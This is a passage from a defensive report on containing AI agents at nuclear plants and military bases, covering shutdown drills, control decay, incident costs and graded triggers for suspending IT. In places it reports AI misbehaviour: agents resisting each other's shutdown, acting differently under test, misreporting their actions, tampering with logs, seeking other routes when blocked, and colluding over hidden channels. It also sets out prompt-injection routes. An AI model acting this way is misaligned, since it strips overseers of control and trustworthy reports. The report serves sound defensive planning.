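
The agents pass the drill if, within a time limit the site has set beforehand, every credential fails and nothing happens after the cut-off. The limit depends on how much harm the agents could do in the meantime. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a test in July during which the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. An hour would be quick enough for an agent that suggests priorities but far too slow for one that can delete the archive in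 two minutes. The site should judge itself by the slowest of several drills, because an average can hide one that took too long. A drill with missing logs counts as a failure, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

An agent's message that it has stopped is not reliable evidence that it has, just as the Replit agent's account of its own actions was not reliable. The agent may have no information about an order waiting in another system's queue. A green light on the supplier's dashboard is not reliable evidence either, because it may show only that the main program has closed.

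Agents may also interfere with one another's shutdown. In controlled tests of 17 models, researchers saw such interference in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*.

Homeland Security News Wire says organisations should be sure that agents will obey an order to stop. A drill cannot prove this because, as the agencies warn, agents may behave differently during tests. It is more important to show that a disobedient agent would have no working access, which a drill can do. Staff should therefore withdraw the access without first asking the agents to finish.

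### What the controls cost and how they decay

Each control slows the agent down or takes away something useful. Controls also tend to weaken over time, usually because someone has a good reason to make an exception.

| Control | Cost | How it decays |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an agent is needed | Weeks of assessment | The agent takes on new tasks that nobody assessed |
| List of permissions | Staff do the steps that the agent may not | Someone adds a permission for one job and leaves it there |
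| Own identity, short-lived credentials | More accounts to manage; long jobs fail when a token expires | After a failed night run, someone installs a permanent key |
| Separate segment | The agent can't look up a manual online | Exceptions build up in the gateway's list |
| Human approval | Waiting, and reviewers' time | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Protected logs | Storage, and people to read them | An update changes the log format and the alerts stop working |
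| Manual substitute | Practice time | Skills fade and printed forms go out of date |
| Stand-down drill | A test network and several people's time | The agents change after the last drill |

Controls can also fail because they are too strict. ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* reports the security company Check Point's warning that users may try to get round controls that interrupt their work too readily. Check Point proposes offering the agent a safe alternative to each blocked action. In its experiments, this stopped attacks about as well as blocking did, and the agents finished nearly as many tasks as they did with no controls. Check Point sells security products and ran the tests in a research setting, but the warning about users is plausible. A site that refuses a permission should check a month later how staff are getting the work done.

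There is little direct evidence on how fast these controls decay. TechInformed cites a survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents they didn't know about. The survey was commissioned by a company that sells identity security for agents, so the figure may be too high, but even half that rate would mean many registers are out of date. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI after deployment and found repeated calls for more guidance, so a plant can't simply copy an established method.

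Human approval is probably the safeguard whose decline is hardest to notice, because the records look the same whether or not anyone reads the requests. A site can test it by occasionally submitting a request that a careful reviewer would reject, such as one to close a report about a leak that has not been fixed. If the reviewer approves it, the site should first check how many requests that person handles in a day.

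The site can make permissions easier to manage by giving each one an end date. The agent then loses any permission that nobody renews, and anyone who still needs it has to explain why. The site should also repeat the stand-down drill before the agent returns to work with a new model, a new tool or a wider permission. Suppliers sometimes change the model with little warning, so the contract should require them to give notice.

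## What suspending IT systems costs and what it prevents

If an agent gets past the limits on its access, the site can still suspend its IT. This stops everything that needs the site's own computers, including staff work. There is no public record of a nuclear plant or military base suspending its IT because of an agent. Evidence of the harm a suspension causes comes from companies that criminals attacked and from an outage at the US National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026.

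### What suspension stops

Suppose an agent on a plant's office network is deleting 100 maintenance records a second from an archive of 600,000, which would empty it in 100 minutes. If staff switch off the servers after ten minutes, they save 90% of the archive, but if they take two hours to decide, they save nothing. If the plant has a recent copy that the agent can't reach, switching off the servers quickly only reduces the work of restoring the records.

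Stealing a large archive usually takes longer than deleting it, because the data have to leave through the site's internet connection. At 100 megabits per second, two terabytes take about 44 hours to transfer, so a suspension on the first day would prevent the theft of much of the data. A base's security drawings might take only a few minutes, though, and a thief who knows their value will copy them first.

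Suspension also stops an agent or intruder from spreading, since neither can log in to a machine that is switched off. This matters most when staff don't know which machines are affected and so can't isolate only those.

Disconnecting a server stops data from leaving it, but a script that an agent started earlier may keep deleting files there until staff switch the server off.

### What suspension can't reach

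Many sites keep their email and documents in accounts on a supplier's cloud servers. Someone who has stolen a password or access token can use these accounts from anywhere, even when every computer at the site is off. To block that access, the site has to cancel the password or token with the supplier, which may require a working computer.

In MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*, Travis Rosiek of the data security company Rubrik warns that fixing a software flaw "does not remove an attacker or rogue AI agent that has gained access". His warning is about patches, but it also applies to shutting systems down. When the servers restart, a stolen token may still work, and a program set to launch at startup may run again.

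Suspending a system doesn't reverse changes an agent has already made. If an agent has changed a bearing's greasing interval from three months to thirteen, the wrong interval is still in the database after the plant switches the system off. It may also be in the printed schedule that mechanics use during the suspension, so copies printed before the agent had access are safer. Suppliers will still fill orders they have already received, and outside servers will still send any emails waiting on them, unless somebody calls to stop them.

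### What the site loses

The servers that collect logs and raise alarms are often part of a site's IT, so a full suspension can leave security staff unable to see an intruder who is still active in a cloud account or on equipment that nobody thought to disconnect. Keeping the monitoring system on a separate network avoids this but leaves one more system running.

Computers that are off also miss security updates. After three weeks off, they restart without the updates released in that time, and attackers may already have tools to exploit the flaws those updates fix.

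Suspending IT systems can cut off phone contact as well as email, because office phones often run over the same network and the list of mobile numbers may be in a shared folder. The people managing the suspension then can't reach each other or the supplier whose agent they are trying to stop.

Switching a machine off erases its working memory, which may hold the only record of which programs were running, what they were connected to and which keys they were using. If the machine was running an agent, the memory may also hold the latest part of the agent's exchange with the model, including the instruction that set off the damage. CISA's guide to ransomware therefore advises organisations to power machines down only if they can't disconnect them. A virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, is easier to handle because staff can pause it and save its memory to a file.

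### Five companies that disconnected their systems

Norsk Hydro, Colonial Pipeline, Marks and Spencer (M&S), Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover all cut off systems after criminals broke in. None of the five incidents involved an AI agent that the company had deployed. They are useful evidence of what a suspension costs, but much weaker evidence of how much harm it would prevent if a site's own agent were the threat, because the site may be able to stop that agent by cancelling one account.

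| Company | What kept running | Main disruption | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Power plants; smelters, with more manual work | Extrusion business at about half its output at first, 70–80% after a week | 550–650 million kroner in the first half of 2019 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | One section, under manual control for a limited time | Pipeline stopped for about five days | Ransom of $4.4 million, partly recovered; lost business and repairs not included |
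| M&S, 2025 | Stores | No online orders for 46 days | About £300 million of operating profit, before insurance and savings |
| Co-op, 2025 | Stores, with gaps on the shelves | Stock ordering disrupted for about two weeks | £206 million in sales and £80 million in profit in the first half of 2025 |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Very little production | Factories stopped for about five weeks | £196 million in one quarter; £1.9 billion across the UK economy |

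The costs are the companies' own figures, except the £1.9 billion, which is an estimate by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyber events. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They also combine the cost of the attack with the cost of disconnecting systems, and no company has published the two separately.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, found ransomware on its network in March 2019. It isolated its plants and told staff to work by hand as far as possible. The attack affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites, according to the BBC. Hydro refused to pay and restored its data from backups. Its power plants ran normally on separate IT. The extrusion business suffered most, since it makes aluminium profiles to order and has to know what each customer wants, whereas a smelter makes much the same metal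 every day. Similarly, a nuclear plant's maintenance department depends more on information that changes from job to job than its reactor does.

A Colonial employee found a ransom note on an office computer shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the US Senate that by 6:10 a.m. the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline to keep the malware from reaching the control systems. Investigators found no sign that the malware had reached them. Colonial normally carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and many petrol stations ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. The pipeline regulator later proposed a fine of nearly $1 million and alleged that Colonial's poor preparation for a manual restart had made the disruption worse.

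Colonial's decision is the hardest of the five to judge, because nobody knows what would have happened if the pipeline had kept running. Managers who are not sure that their control systems are separate from the IT network have to stop the physical equipment as well as the IT. If Colonial had been able to show within an hour that the malware couldn't reach its control systems, it might have kept the fuel moving. Operators of a nuclear plant with a data diode and an up-to-date network drawing should find this easier to show.

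Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems after discovering an attack at the end of August 2025, and began a phased restart of production on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the loss at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations in the UK, many of them suppliers with no other customers. Most of the loss was therefore not the cost of restoring computers. A plant or base that estimates only its own losses could overlook what its shutdown does to others. For example, a base that stops issuing spare parts may ground aircraft elsewhere.

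### Whether early disconnection speeds recovery

Co-op and M&S are the nearest thing to a comparison. Both sell food in British shops, and the same criminal group claimed both attacks, within days of each other. The attackers ran ransomware on M&S's systems, but told the BBC that Co-op had disconnected its network before they could run it there. Co-op's ordering systems were recovering by mid-May, about two weeks after it disclosed the attack. M&S resumed online orders on 10 June.

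Jen Ellis, a security specialist, told the BBC that Co-op seemed to have accepted immediate disruption to avoid longer disruption later, and that this looked like a good decision. Her explanation is plausible because a company whose files are encrypted has to rebuild many of its servers before it can use them, while one that disconnected in time mainly has to check them.

But the comparison can't show how much time Co-op saved by disconnecting its systems. Reopening an online clothing shop is a different job from restoring deliveries to food stores, and M&S's own food stores stayed open throughout. Co-op had seen M&S's trouble a week earlier, so its staff were probably more alert. A company that notices an intruder early may also have better monitoring and backups, which would speed up recovery even if it disconnected nothing. And the claim that ransomware was about to run comes mainly from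 the criminals.

Jaguar Land Rover also presented its shutdown as a quick, protective step, but its factories stood idle for about five weeks. A fast shutdown therefore doesn't guarantee a fast recovery, though the company might have lost more by waiting. Early disconnection can be credited with limiting how much there is to repair, but the evidence is too weak to estimate how many days of downtime it prevents.

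Co-op's figures may be the best available estimate of what a suspension alone costs, because they apparently include no losses from encryption. The disconnection came too late to stop the attackers from copying the personal details of all 6.5 million members, a theft that Co-op's chief executive confirmed in July 2025.

### Three days without NSANet

The NSA outage is closer to the case of a base. NSANet, the agency's classified internal network, is separate from the internet, according to Qubit's *Napok óta áll az amerikai hírszerzés egyik legfontosabb titkos hálózata* (2026). It began to fail on 17 November 2026, during maintenance. The agency called this a "temporary degradation" and said its mission-critical capabilities remained fully operational, according to the Associated Press' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

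Most staff at the headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, soon had little to do. BolNews' *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted* reports that the recorded message for employees on the first day initially told non-essential staff to arrive at staggered times, then told everyone to come in as usual, and by night said the campus was closed to most of them. Some staff came in at their allotted time, couldn't log in and went home, according to SBS's *미 국가안보국 핵심 내부 통신망 사흘 넘게 '먹통'*.

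UA.News' *Outage in US NSA systems affects facility in Georgia* reports that staff there couldn't reach classified information through their home networks, so working from home was not much of a substitute. Sites that handle secrets mostly can't send people home with a laptop when an office system fails, as companies often can. The agency hasn't published a cost. If half the employees at a hub of 20,000 lost three days each, the total would be 30,000 working days.

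The main intelligence work appears to have continued. In CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026), several officials said that the most sensitive collection systems were still running and that the agency had several backups. Many of its other networks were so old and so strictly separated that the disruption never reached them. A former official said that a US official in a Middle Eastern capital might be unable to open a report on NSANet for a while, but would get the intelligence through another channel. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* that backup centres around the country were expected to take over work from headquarters.

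Accounts conflict on two points. The first is how badly the outage affected the agency's site in Georgia, which supports operations in the Middle East during the war with Iran. CNN's four sources said it had affected operations there and that staff couldn't use NSANet to talk to colleagues in the region. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites two sources who said intelligence operations at the site did not suffer. Both accounts could be true if staff lost their usual channel but had adequate backups. However, delays are hard to see from outside, and officials have good reasons not to describe them during a war.

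Reports also disagree about when the network came back. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites two sources who said on Wednesday that it was already running again. CNN was still reporting on Thursday that employees were locked out, and the agency confirmed normal conditions only on Friday. The most likely explanation comes from a source in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026), who said that the network was working but that logging in put the most strain on it, so managers had to let people back in gradually. A network can therefore be running for technicians two days before it is much use to everyone else.

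### The cause of the NSANet outage

Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, blamed the NSANet outage on updates to PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. Officials said the outage was not a cyberattack, and the cause they gave does not involve an AI agent. Some NSA systems did not restart properly after technicians installed the updates, which fixed two serious flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA Urge Immediate Patching of PHP2Shell Flaws* reports that the NSA had itself told organisations in October to patch affected systems or take them offline.

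AI did play a part earlier. OpenAI says a researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical PHP flaw and the security company Wiz discovered both flaws independently, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. Matishak wrote during the outage that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability, but OpenAI had given its more specific account four weeks earlier. Since Wiz also found the flaws, the updates might well have been necessary without OpenAI's model, though perhaps later.

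The explanation of the outage is credible but incomplete. Several news organisations heard it from different sources, and old systems often fail to restart after updates. One of Matishak's sources said NSANet had been unstable for weeks, so the updates may have brought down a network that was already in trouble. Clayton dated the PHP update to about ten days before the outage, but the fixes came out on 21 October, nearly four weeks before it. He may have meant the date the NSA installed them. No technical report is public. Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December. The explanation had not changed when the network returned to normal.

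For a site with AI agents, the outage is evidence about the effects of losing IT, but not about the risk from AI. It suggests that an organisation with separate networks and several backups can keep its most urgent work going for three days without its main internal network. The NSA was better prepared than most, however, because few organisations spend as much on backups, and a plant's office network may have no backup system.

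The outage also shows that urgent maintenance can take down the network staff were trying to protect. As AI finds more flaws, sites will have to install more updates quickly. Senator Mark Warner said this puts "tremendous strain on systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change". A site that practises working without its IT in case its agents misbehave will get some use from the practice even if they never do.

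### A nuclear plant without its office IT

No plant has published a test of how long it could run with its IT suspended, so the effects have to be worked out function by function. The table assumes that the reactor is running, the OT is properly separated and the staff have printed procedures.

| Function | During a suspension | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor control and protection | Continues on the OT side | Nothing directly |
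| Guards and door locks | Continue, if the badge system is separate | Staff have to add and remove people by hand |
| Calls to the grid operator and emergency services | Continue by dedicated phone line or radio | Ordinary office phones may be dead |
| Operators' rounds and shift log | Move to paper | Trends are harder to spot |
| Work permits | Move to paper forms and tags | Each permit takes longer to prepare and check |
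| Radiation dose records | Move to personal dosimeters and paper | Staff have to add up each worker's total by hand |
| Spare parts | Storekeepers search the shelves and order by phone | Finding the exact certified part |
| Tests of safety equipment | Continue from a printed schedule | Missing procedures, people or results |

When a plant suspends its IT systems, work permits are likely to cause trouble first. Before a mechanic opens a pump, the permit has to state which valves are closed and which breakers are off, and someone has to check it against the plant's drawings and every other job in progress. This is quick with software and slower on paper. Because a mistake could injure the mechanic or disable the wrong pump, a careful plant would do fewer jobs rather than rush the checks.

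Suppose a plant normally finishes 60 maintenance jobs a day but only 20 when it works on paper. After two weeks on paper, it is 560 jobs behind. If it can then finish ten more jobs a day than come in, it needs another eight weeks to catch up. Most of the 560 jobs can wait, but planners have to pick out the few urgent ones by hand because the computer that would sort them is off.

Tests of safety equipment set a firmer limit. The standard US licence conditions allow a plant to extend the interval between tests by a quarter, so it can do a 31-day test nearly eight days late. During a suspension, an operator can still start a backup pump and write down its flow, but may not be able to complete the test if it needs a calculation, a calibration record or an earlier result that is only on the office network. If the plant can't show that the equipment works, it may have to treat the equipment as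 out of service, and the licence often allows only a few days in that state before the reactor has to shut down.

A well-prepared plant could probably run without its IT systems for several days with little difficulty, and perhaps for a few weeks with growing delays. A plant without printed procedures might have trouble on the first day. These are rough estimates, and a plant can get a better one by running its maintenance department on paper for a day and counting the finished jobs.

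If an agent starts deleting work orders, suspending the planning software would cost a plant more during refuelling than in a quiet month. During refuelling, the plant may have around a thousand extra workers on site and thousands of jobs to coordinate, so it depends on the software far more than usual. The reactor is already off, but the fuel still needs cooling and the plant earns nothing until the work is done.

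### A military base without its office IT

A military base can keep many basic functions going for a long time without its ordinary IT. Guards can check identity cards by eye, patrols and the control tower use radio, and generators run without email. The base's officers have to find out which command and weapons networks depend on that IT before they switch anything off.

Maintenance, fuel and supply records would move to paper. A soldier can write down how much fuel a truck took, but ordering a spare part is harder because the stock system usually covers many bases and the part may be in another state. The base can phone in the order if the other end's computers are still running, but if every base has suspended the same system, nobody can look up where the part is.

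Aircraft depend especially on their records. Suppose a squadron has 20 aircraft that each fly 25 hours a month and need an inspection every 100 flying hours. About five are due for inspection each month. If mechanics can't get the maintenance history or the parts list, those five stay on the ground, and five more join them the next month. The first week would look almost normal, so a commander who judged the suspension by that week would underestimate the disruption.

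Staff who work only on a classified network have the least to fall back on, as the NSANet outage showed. The agency's Georgia site is at Fort Gordon, an Army base, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA outage disrupts US intelligence facility supporting Middle East operations*. Nothing in the reports suggests that the base's gates, power or radios failed, so an organisation on a base can lose its main network while the rest of the base keeps operating. A base that suspends the office network its tenants share may also cut off a unit whose work supports a war thousands of miles away, and the officer who gives the order may not know what that unit does.

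## Choosing between stopping an agent, isolating a network and suspending all IT

Staff can respond in six ways to an agent that may be doing harm. From narrowest to widest, they can revoke one credential, stop one agent, stop all agents, isolate a network segment, cut the site's outside connections, or suspend all IT. If the site has already divided its network into segments, all six may be available within minutes. Staff then have to choose one before they know how far the problem has spread.

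### What each response requires and leaves exposed

| Response | What staff must know first | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke one credential | Which credential it is and which systems accept it | Whatever the agent can reach with its other credentials |
| Stop one agent | Which agent it is and where it runs | Programs it has started; stolen copies of its credentials |
| Stop all agents | Every agent on the site, including AI features inside other products | Systems that an intruder can reach with an agent's account |
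| Isolate a segment | Which machines the agent has reached and every connection they have | Everything inside the segment; data that has already left it |
| Cut outside connections | Every route out, including contractors' remote access and mobile links | Everything an agent or script on site can reach; cloud accounts |
| Suspend all IT | Which safety, security and military functions depend on IT | Cloud accounts; records that are already wrong |

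To stop an agent, staff have to shut down the software that runs its tools, because telling the model to stop may not work. Cutting outside connections prevents an agent from choosing new actions if its model runs on a supplier's servers, but an agent whose model runs on site carries on. Either way, the cut ends any theft of data over those connections.

A wider response doesn't automatically include the narrower ones. Even suspending all IT leaves cloud accounts open, so staff should revoke the agent's credentials whichever response they choose.

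CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) lists considerations for weighing these options: the effect on the organisation's mission and services, how long containment will last, whether it will be full or partial, and how it will affect the evidence. The playbooks are for US civilian agencies dealing with confirmed malicious activity. They exclude national security systems, such as a base's classified network, and incidents that seem purely unintentional, which may include an agent misreading its instructions. The list is still useful in both cases, but it doesn't include a way to weigh one item against another.

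### A rule for comparing the responses

One way to do that is to choose the response with the lowest value of

D + p × r × L

A response causes disruption that costs D and leaves a share r of L, the loss that a serious compromise would cause if nobody did anything. The probability that the site faces such a compromise is p. Doing nothing means that D is 0 and r is 1.

The figures in the table are invented, with L set at $200 million. The last four columns give the total cost in millions of dollars at different values of p.

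| Response | D | r | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 190.0 |
| Revoke one credential | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 10.1 | 50.1 | 95.1 |
| Isolate a segment | 2 | 0.15 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 30.5 |
| Suspend all IT | 20 | 0.05 | 20.1 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |

A wider response is a better choice than a narrower one when p exceeds the extra cost (the difference in D) divided by the extra loss prevented (the difference in r times L). Isolation costs $1.9 million more than revoking the credential and prevents another 35% of the loss, or $70 million, so it is the better choice when p is above about 2.7%. Suspension costs $18 million more than isolation and prevents only another 10% of the loss, or $20 million, so it is the better choice only when p is above 90%.

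The threshold for suspension depends heavily on the size of the loss. If L is $2 billion, the extra 10% is worth $200 million, and suspension becomes cheaper than isolation above 9%. A plant and a base with identical networks could reasonably respond differently to the same alarm if the base's files are worth ten times as much to an enemy.

Suppose L is $200 million again, but the agent also holds credentials for outside services, which keep working when the site's computers are off. If this raises r for suspension to 0.12, suspension prevents only $6 million more than isolation even when the compromise is certain, so it is never worth an extra $18 million. The site would do better to cancel the outside credentials, which would also lower r for isolation.

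### When p is poorly known

In a real incident, p is a guess based on a few alerts. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) and similar research describe the defender's position as a "belief state", a set of probabilities that the defender updates with each new measurement.

Suppose staff put the chance of a serious compromise, p, at 2%. A monitoring tool then raises an alert that appears in 60% of real compromises and 3% of harmless situations. Because the alert is 20 times as likely in a real compromise, p rises to about 29%, far above the threshold for isolation. A second, independent alert of the same strength would raise p to about 89%, just short of the 90% needed for suspension. But two alerts are rarely independent, and if they come from tools that read the same log, the second adds almost no information.

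*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) gives some theoretical support for using thresholds. It models a defender who can't see the attacker and has to judge from alerts and login attempts. The defender can take a fixed series of actions, such as revoking users' certificates, and the last is to block all outside access. The paper proves that a set of thresholds, one for each remaining action, is an optimal policy. *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) shows that when there is only one action, an optimal policy is to take it once the probability of an intrusion passes a fixed level.

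These results support the form of the rule but don't supply its numbers. They also assume that the attacker enters through the network's public gateway, so blocking it ends the intrusion. An agent running on the site's own server is already past the gateway, so blocking the gateway may change very little.

Staff often don't need an exact value of p. With the invented figures and an L of $200 million, isolation is the cheapest response in the table for any p between 5% and 60%, so staff don't need to settle whether p is 20% or 40%. With an L of $2 billion, the 9% threshold falls within that range, so another hour of investigation could change the decision.

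r can matter as much as p, and people are less likely to question it. If isolation leaves 25% of the loss instead of 15%, suspension becomes worthwhile when p is above 45% instead of 90%. An engineer who spends an hour finding one forgotten connection out of the isolated segment may inform the decision more than an analyst who spends that hour studying alerts.

### What delay costs

The table does not account for the time it takes to decide. If each hour of delay adds 0.05 to r for every response, because the agent keeps deleting or copying files, then with p at 30% and L at $200 million, an hour's wait costs $3 million on average. That is more than the $2 million cost of isolation, so in this case staff should isolate the segment at once and investigate afterwards.

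Isolation is well suited to an unconfirmed alarm because staff can reconnect the segment if the alarm turns out to be false. Isolating it for one hour should also cost much less than $2 million. Even a brief suspension is expensive, because much of the cost comes from switching everything off and restarting it.

Defenders may have reason to wait, however. CISA warns that some intruders watch defenders and change their methods when they notice a response. It advises defenders to learn as much as they can about the attacker before they act, while considering the risk of leaving the intruder in place.

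This advice fits a patient human spy better than a site's own agent that is deleting records, because the agent deletes more files every minute that staff watch it. Even so, an agent can react to a partial response. When blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol often looked for another way to finish its task. Staff should therefore revoke all of an agent's credentials at once, because if they revoke them one at a time, the agent may switch to those that still work.

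### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The rule compares average costs, which is reasonable for losses that an organisation can absorb. But some losses would end a company or kill people, and later savings can't make up for them. Suppose p is 1% and L is $2 billion. Isolation then costs $5 million on average and suspension $21 million, so the rule favours isolation. But if the compromise is real, the total cost is $302 million with isolation and $120 million with suspension. An organisation that could survive losing $120 million but not $302 million might sensibly pay the extra $16 million, on average, as insurance.

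A site can build this into its plans as a precautionary threshold, a low value of p above which it suspends its IT regardless of the rule's result. The argument for a threshold is stronger when the harm can't be undone, as when an enemy obtains a base's deployment plans, than when a plant can restore deleted work orders from a backup. Estimates of small probabilities are also unreliable. If staff put p at 0.5% and the true figure is 3%, they may not find out from experience, because such events are rare.

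Precaution has a weakness as a rule for deciding when to suspend IT, because suspension can also cause irreversible harm. While IT is suspended, a mistake on a paper permit can kill a mechanic, and a unit in combat can lose the support of a base that is offline. If any conceivable catastrophe justified suspension, a site would have to suspend its IT whenever an agent did something odd, and the catastrophes that suspension might cause would be an equally good reason to restart it at once.

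The threshold therefore needs to specify a particular harm and how the agent could cause it. Suspension should also be able to prevent that harm. This rules out some of the most alarming loss estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. IBTimes UK reports that he estimated possible losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if he is right, a single site should not use that sum as its L, because suspending its own IT would remove only a few machines from such a swarm.

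At a nuclear plant with a data diode, the irreversible harm an office agent could most easily cause is probably the theft of security documents. Suspension can prevent this only before the files leave the site, so staff need to be able to apply a precautionary threshold for theft within minutes.

### The case for suspending everything

Full suspension is easiest to defend when staff don't know which machines the agent has reached, can't trust the logs that would tell them, and have many systems that share administrator accounts. All three conditions make narrower responses less effective. Isolation works only if staff draw the boundary in the right place, and an agent with an administrator account may be able to change the firewall that enforces it.

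ASD's ACSC and its partners describe how these conditions can arise together when a compromised agent alters logs and passes malicious plans to other agents through hidden channels, which makes the damage hard to attribute and contain. Agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with logs, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, although they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people.

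This kind of uncertainty raises r for the narrower responses. Suppose that revoking one credential now leaves 90% of the loss and isolation leaves 50%, while suspension still leaves 5%. If L is $200 million, suspension is now cheaper than isolation when p is above 20%, whereas the threshold was 90% before. Staff who have just found an unexplained administrator login in two segments could easily put p above 20%.

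### The case against suspending everything

The best objection is that staff rarely have to choose between isolating one segment and switching off everything. Within an hour, they can stop all agents, cut outside connections, reset the administrator accounts and isolate the worst segment. Suppose this combination costs $5 million and leaves 8% of the loss, L. Suspension would cost another $15 million and prevent only another 3% of L. If L is $200 million, suspension would not be worthwhile at any probability. If L is $2 billion, it would be worthwhile only at a probability above 25%.

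Suspension also deprives staff of information they need to find out what happened, including monitoring data and the contents of the machines' memory. The intrusion may also have spread less than staff feared. At Kudankulam, the intruders did not reach the reactor controls, so switching off every office computer might have protected more office data but would have done little to protect the reactor.

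The objection depends on preparation. A site that has no list of its administrator accounts can't reset them all in an hour, and a site with one flat network has no segment to isolate. The combination isn't available to such a site, and suspension may be the only response that works. The case for suspension is also strongest in the first hours, when staff know least. As they learn more about the spread, a narrower response tends to become more attractive, unless they find that it has failed.

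### Shutdowns that an attacker provokes

If a site always suspends its IT at the first sign of a rogue agent, an attacker can easily shut it down without controlling anything there. A hidden instruction in a contractor's email might be enough to make an agent open a decoy file, which sets off the alarm and leads the site to suspend its IT. With the invented figures, each false alarm would cost the site $20 million.

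Four such alarms in a year would cost $80 million. Staff might well ignore the fifth, and an attacker could wait until then to launch the real attack.

A shutdown in Britain shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of damage apart. In August 2026 it emerged that a small power plant had been down for four days after a cyber attack attributed to Iranian hackers. ITPro's *Iran power plant closure is a warning to all businesses* reports that the government has not said whether the attack affected the control systems directly or the plant was disconnected as a precaution. If the plant was disconnected as a precaution, the attackers stopped a generator without having to disable it. There is no evidence that they planned to trigger a precautionary shutdown. The government has confirmed that the wider energy system was never at risk.

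Research on optimal responses mostly leaves out attackers who try to provoke a shutdown. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), the attacker chooses when to start and stop, which is more realistic than an attack that begins at random. But the attacker's best strategy there is to compromise as many servers as possible without being detected. An attacker trying to provoke a shutdown wants to be detected, so a response threshold that works well against a stealthy attacker could help this one.

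False alarms can also arise without an attacker. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* counts seven major US outages in the six days to 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible for that month's disruptions. He also said he was 98% certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. A base that suspended its IT because of the remark about superintelligence would have caused an unnecessary outage.

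### Graded triggers

Graded triggers make false alarms less disruptive by matching each response to the strength of the evidence. A single odd action by an agent is enough only to revoke that agent's access, while suspending all IT requires evidence that is much harder to fake. The table gives an example for a plant.

| Trigger | Response | What an attacker would need to fake it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent opens a decoy file | Revoke its credentials and stop it | One hidden instruction in a document |
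| A second agent behaves the same way, or an agent can't be identified | Stop all agents | Hidden instructions that reach several agents |
| Unexplained changes continue in one segment after the agents have stopped | Isolate the segment | Working access to machines in that segment |
| Large amounts of data leave several segments for an unknown address | Cut outside connections | Access to several segments and a way out |
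| Two independent sources show that an intruder controls administrator accounts and that isolation has failed | Suspend all IT | Something close to a real compromise |

With these triggers, the email that cost the site $20 million would lead only to a revoked credential, at a hypothetical cost of about $0.1 million. An attacker could still provoke a full suspension, but only by first breaking into much of the network, and by then suspension might be the right response.

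ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is sensible for the first row, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. A site should be much more reluctant to automate the last row, because a flaw in the monitoring software could shut the site down even without an attack.

The scheme should let staff skip steps. If the first sign of trouble is an unknown administrator account active in four segments, staff should go directly to the row that fits, without waiting for a decoy alarm. The site should also keep the exact triggers confidential, particularly from its agents, because a maintenance agent that can read the emergency plan may reveal it to anyone who manages to inject an instruction.

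Graded triggers can delay the response, because evidence that is hard to fake usually takes longer to collect, and a fast agent may finish its work in the meantime. A site where an agent could send out the most valuable files in ten minutes might reasonably cut outside connections on weaker evidence and accept a few false alarms.

### Observations that should change the decision

New information can change any of the four terms in the rule, which can make a wider or narrower response more attractive.

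| Observation | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses an agent's credential after the agent has stopped | Wider | An intruder probably has a copy, so p rises |
| The same unexplained change appears in two segments | Wider | Isolating one of them leaves more of the loss |
| Server logs have gaps or disagree with the network equipment's own records | Wider | Staff can't tell where to draw the boundary |
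| The agent could reach the backups | Wider | The site may not be able to restore its records, so L rises |
| An administrator confirms that the activity was planned maintenance | Narrower | p falls sharply |
| The activity stops when staff revoke the credential | Narrower | The cheap response seems to have worked |
| A recent, tested backup exists that the agent couldn't reach | Narrower, for deletion | L falls, though the backup is no help against theft |
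| The plant is refuelling or the base is supporting an operation | Narrower | D for suspension is higher than usual |
| The agent holds credentials for outside services | Narrower, after cancelling them | Suspending the site's computers prevents less |

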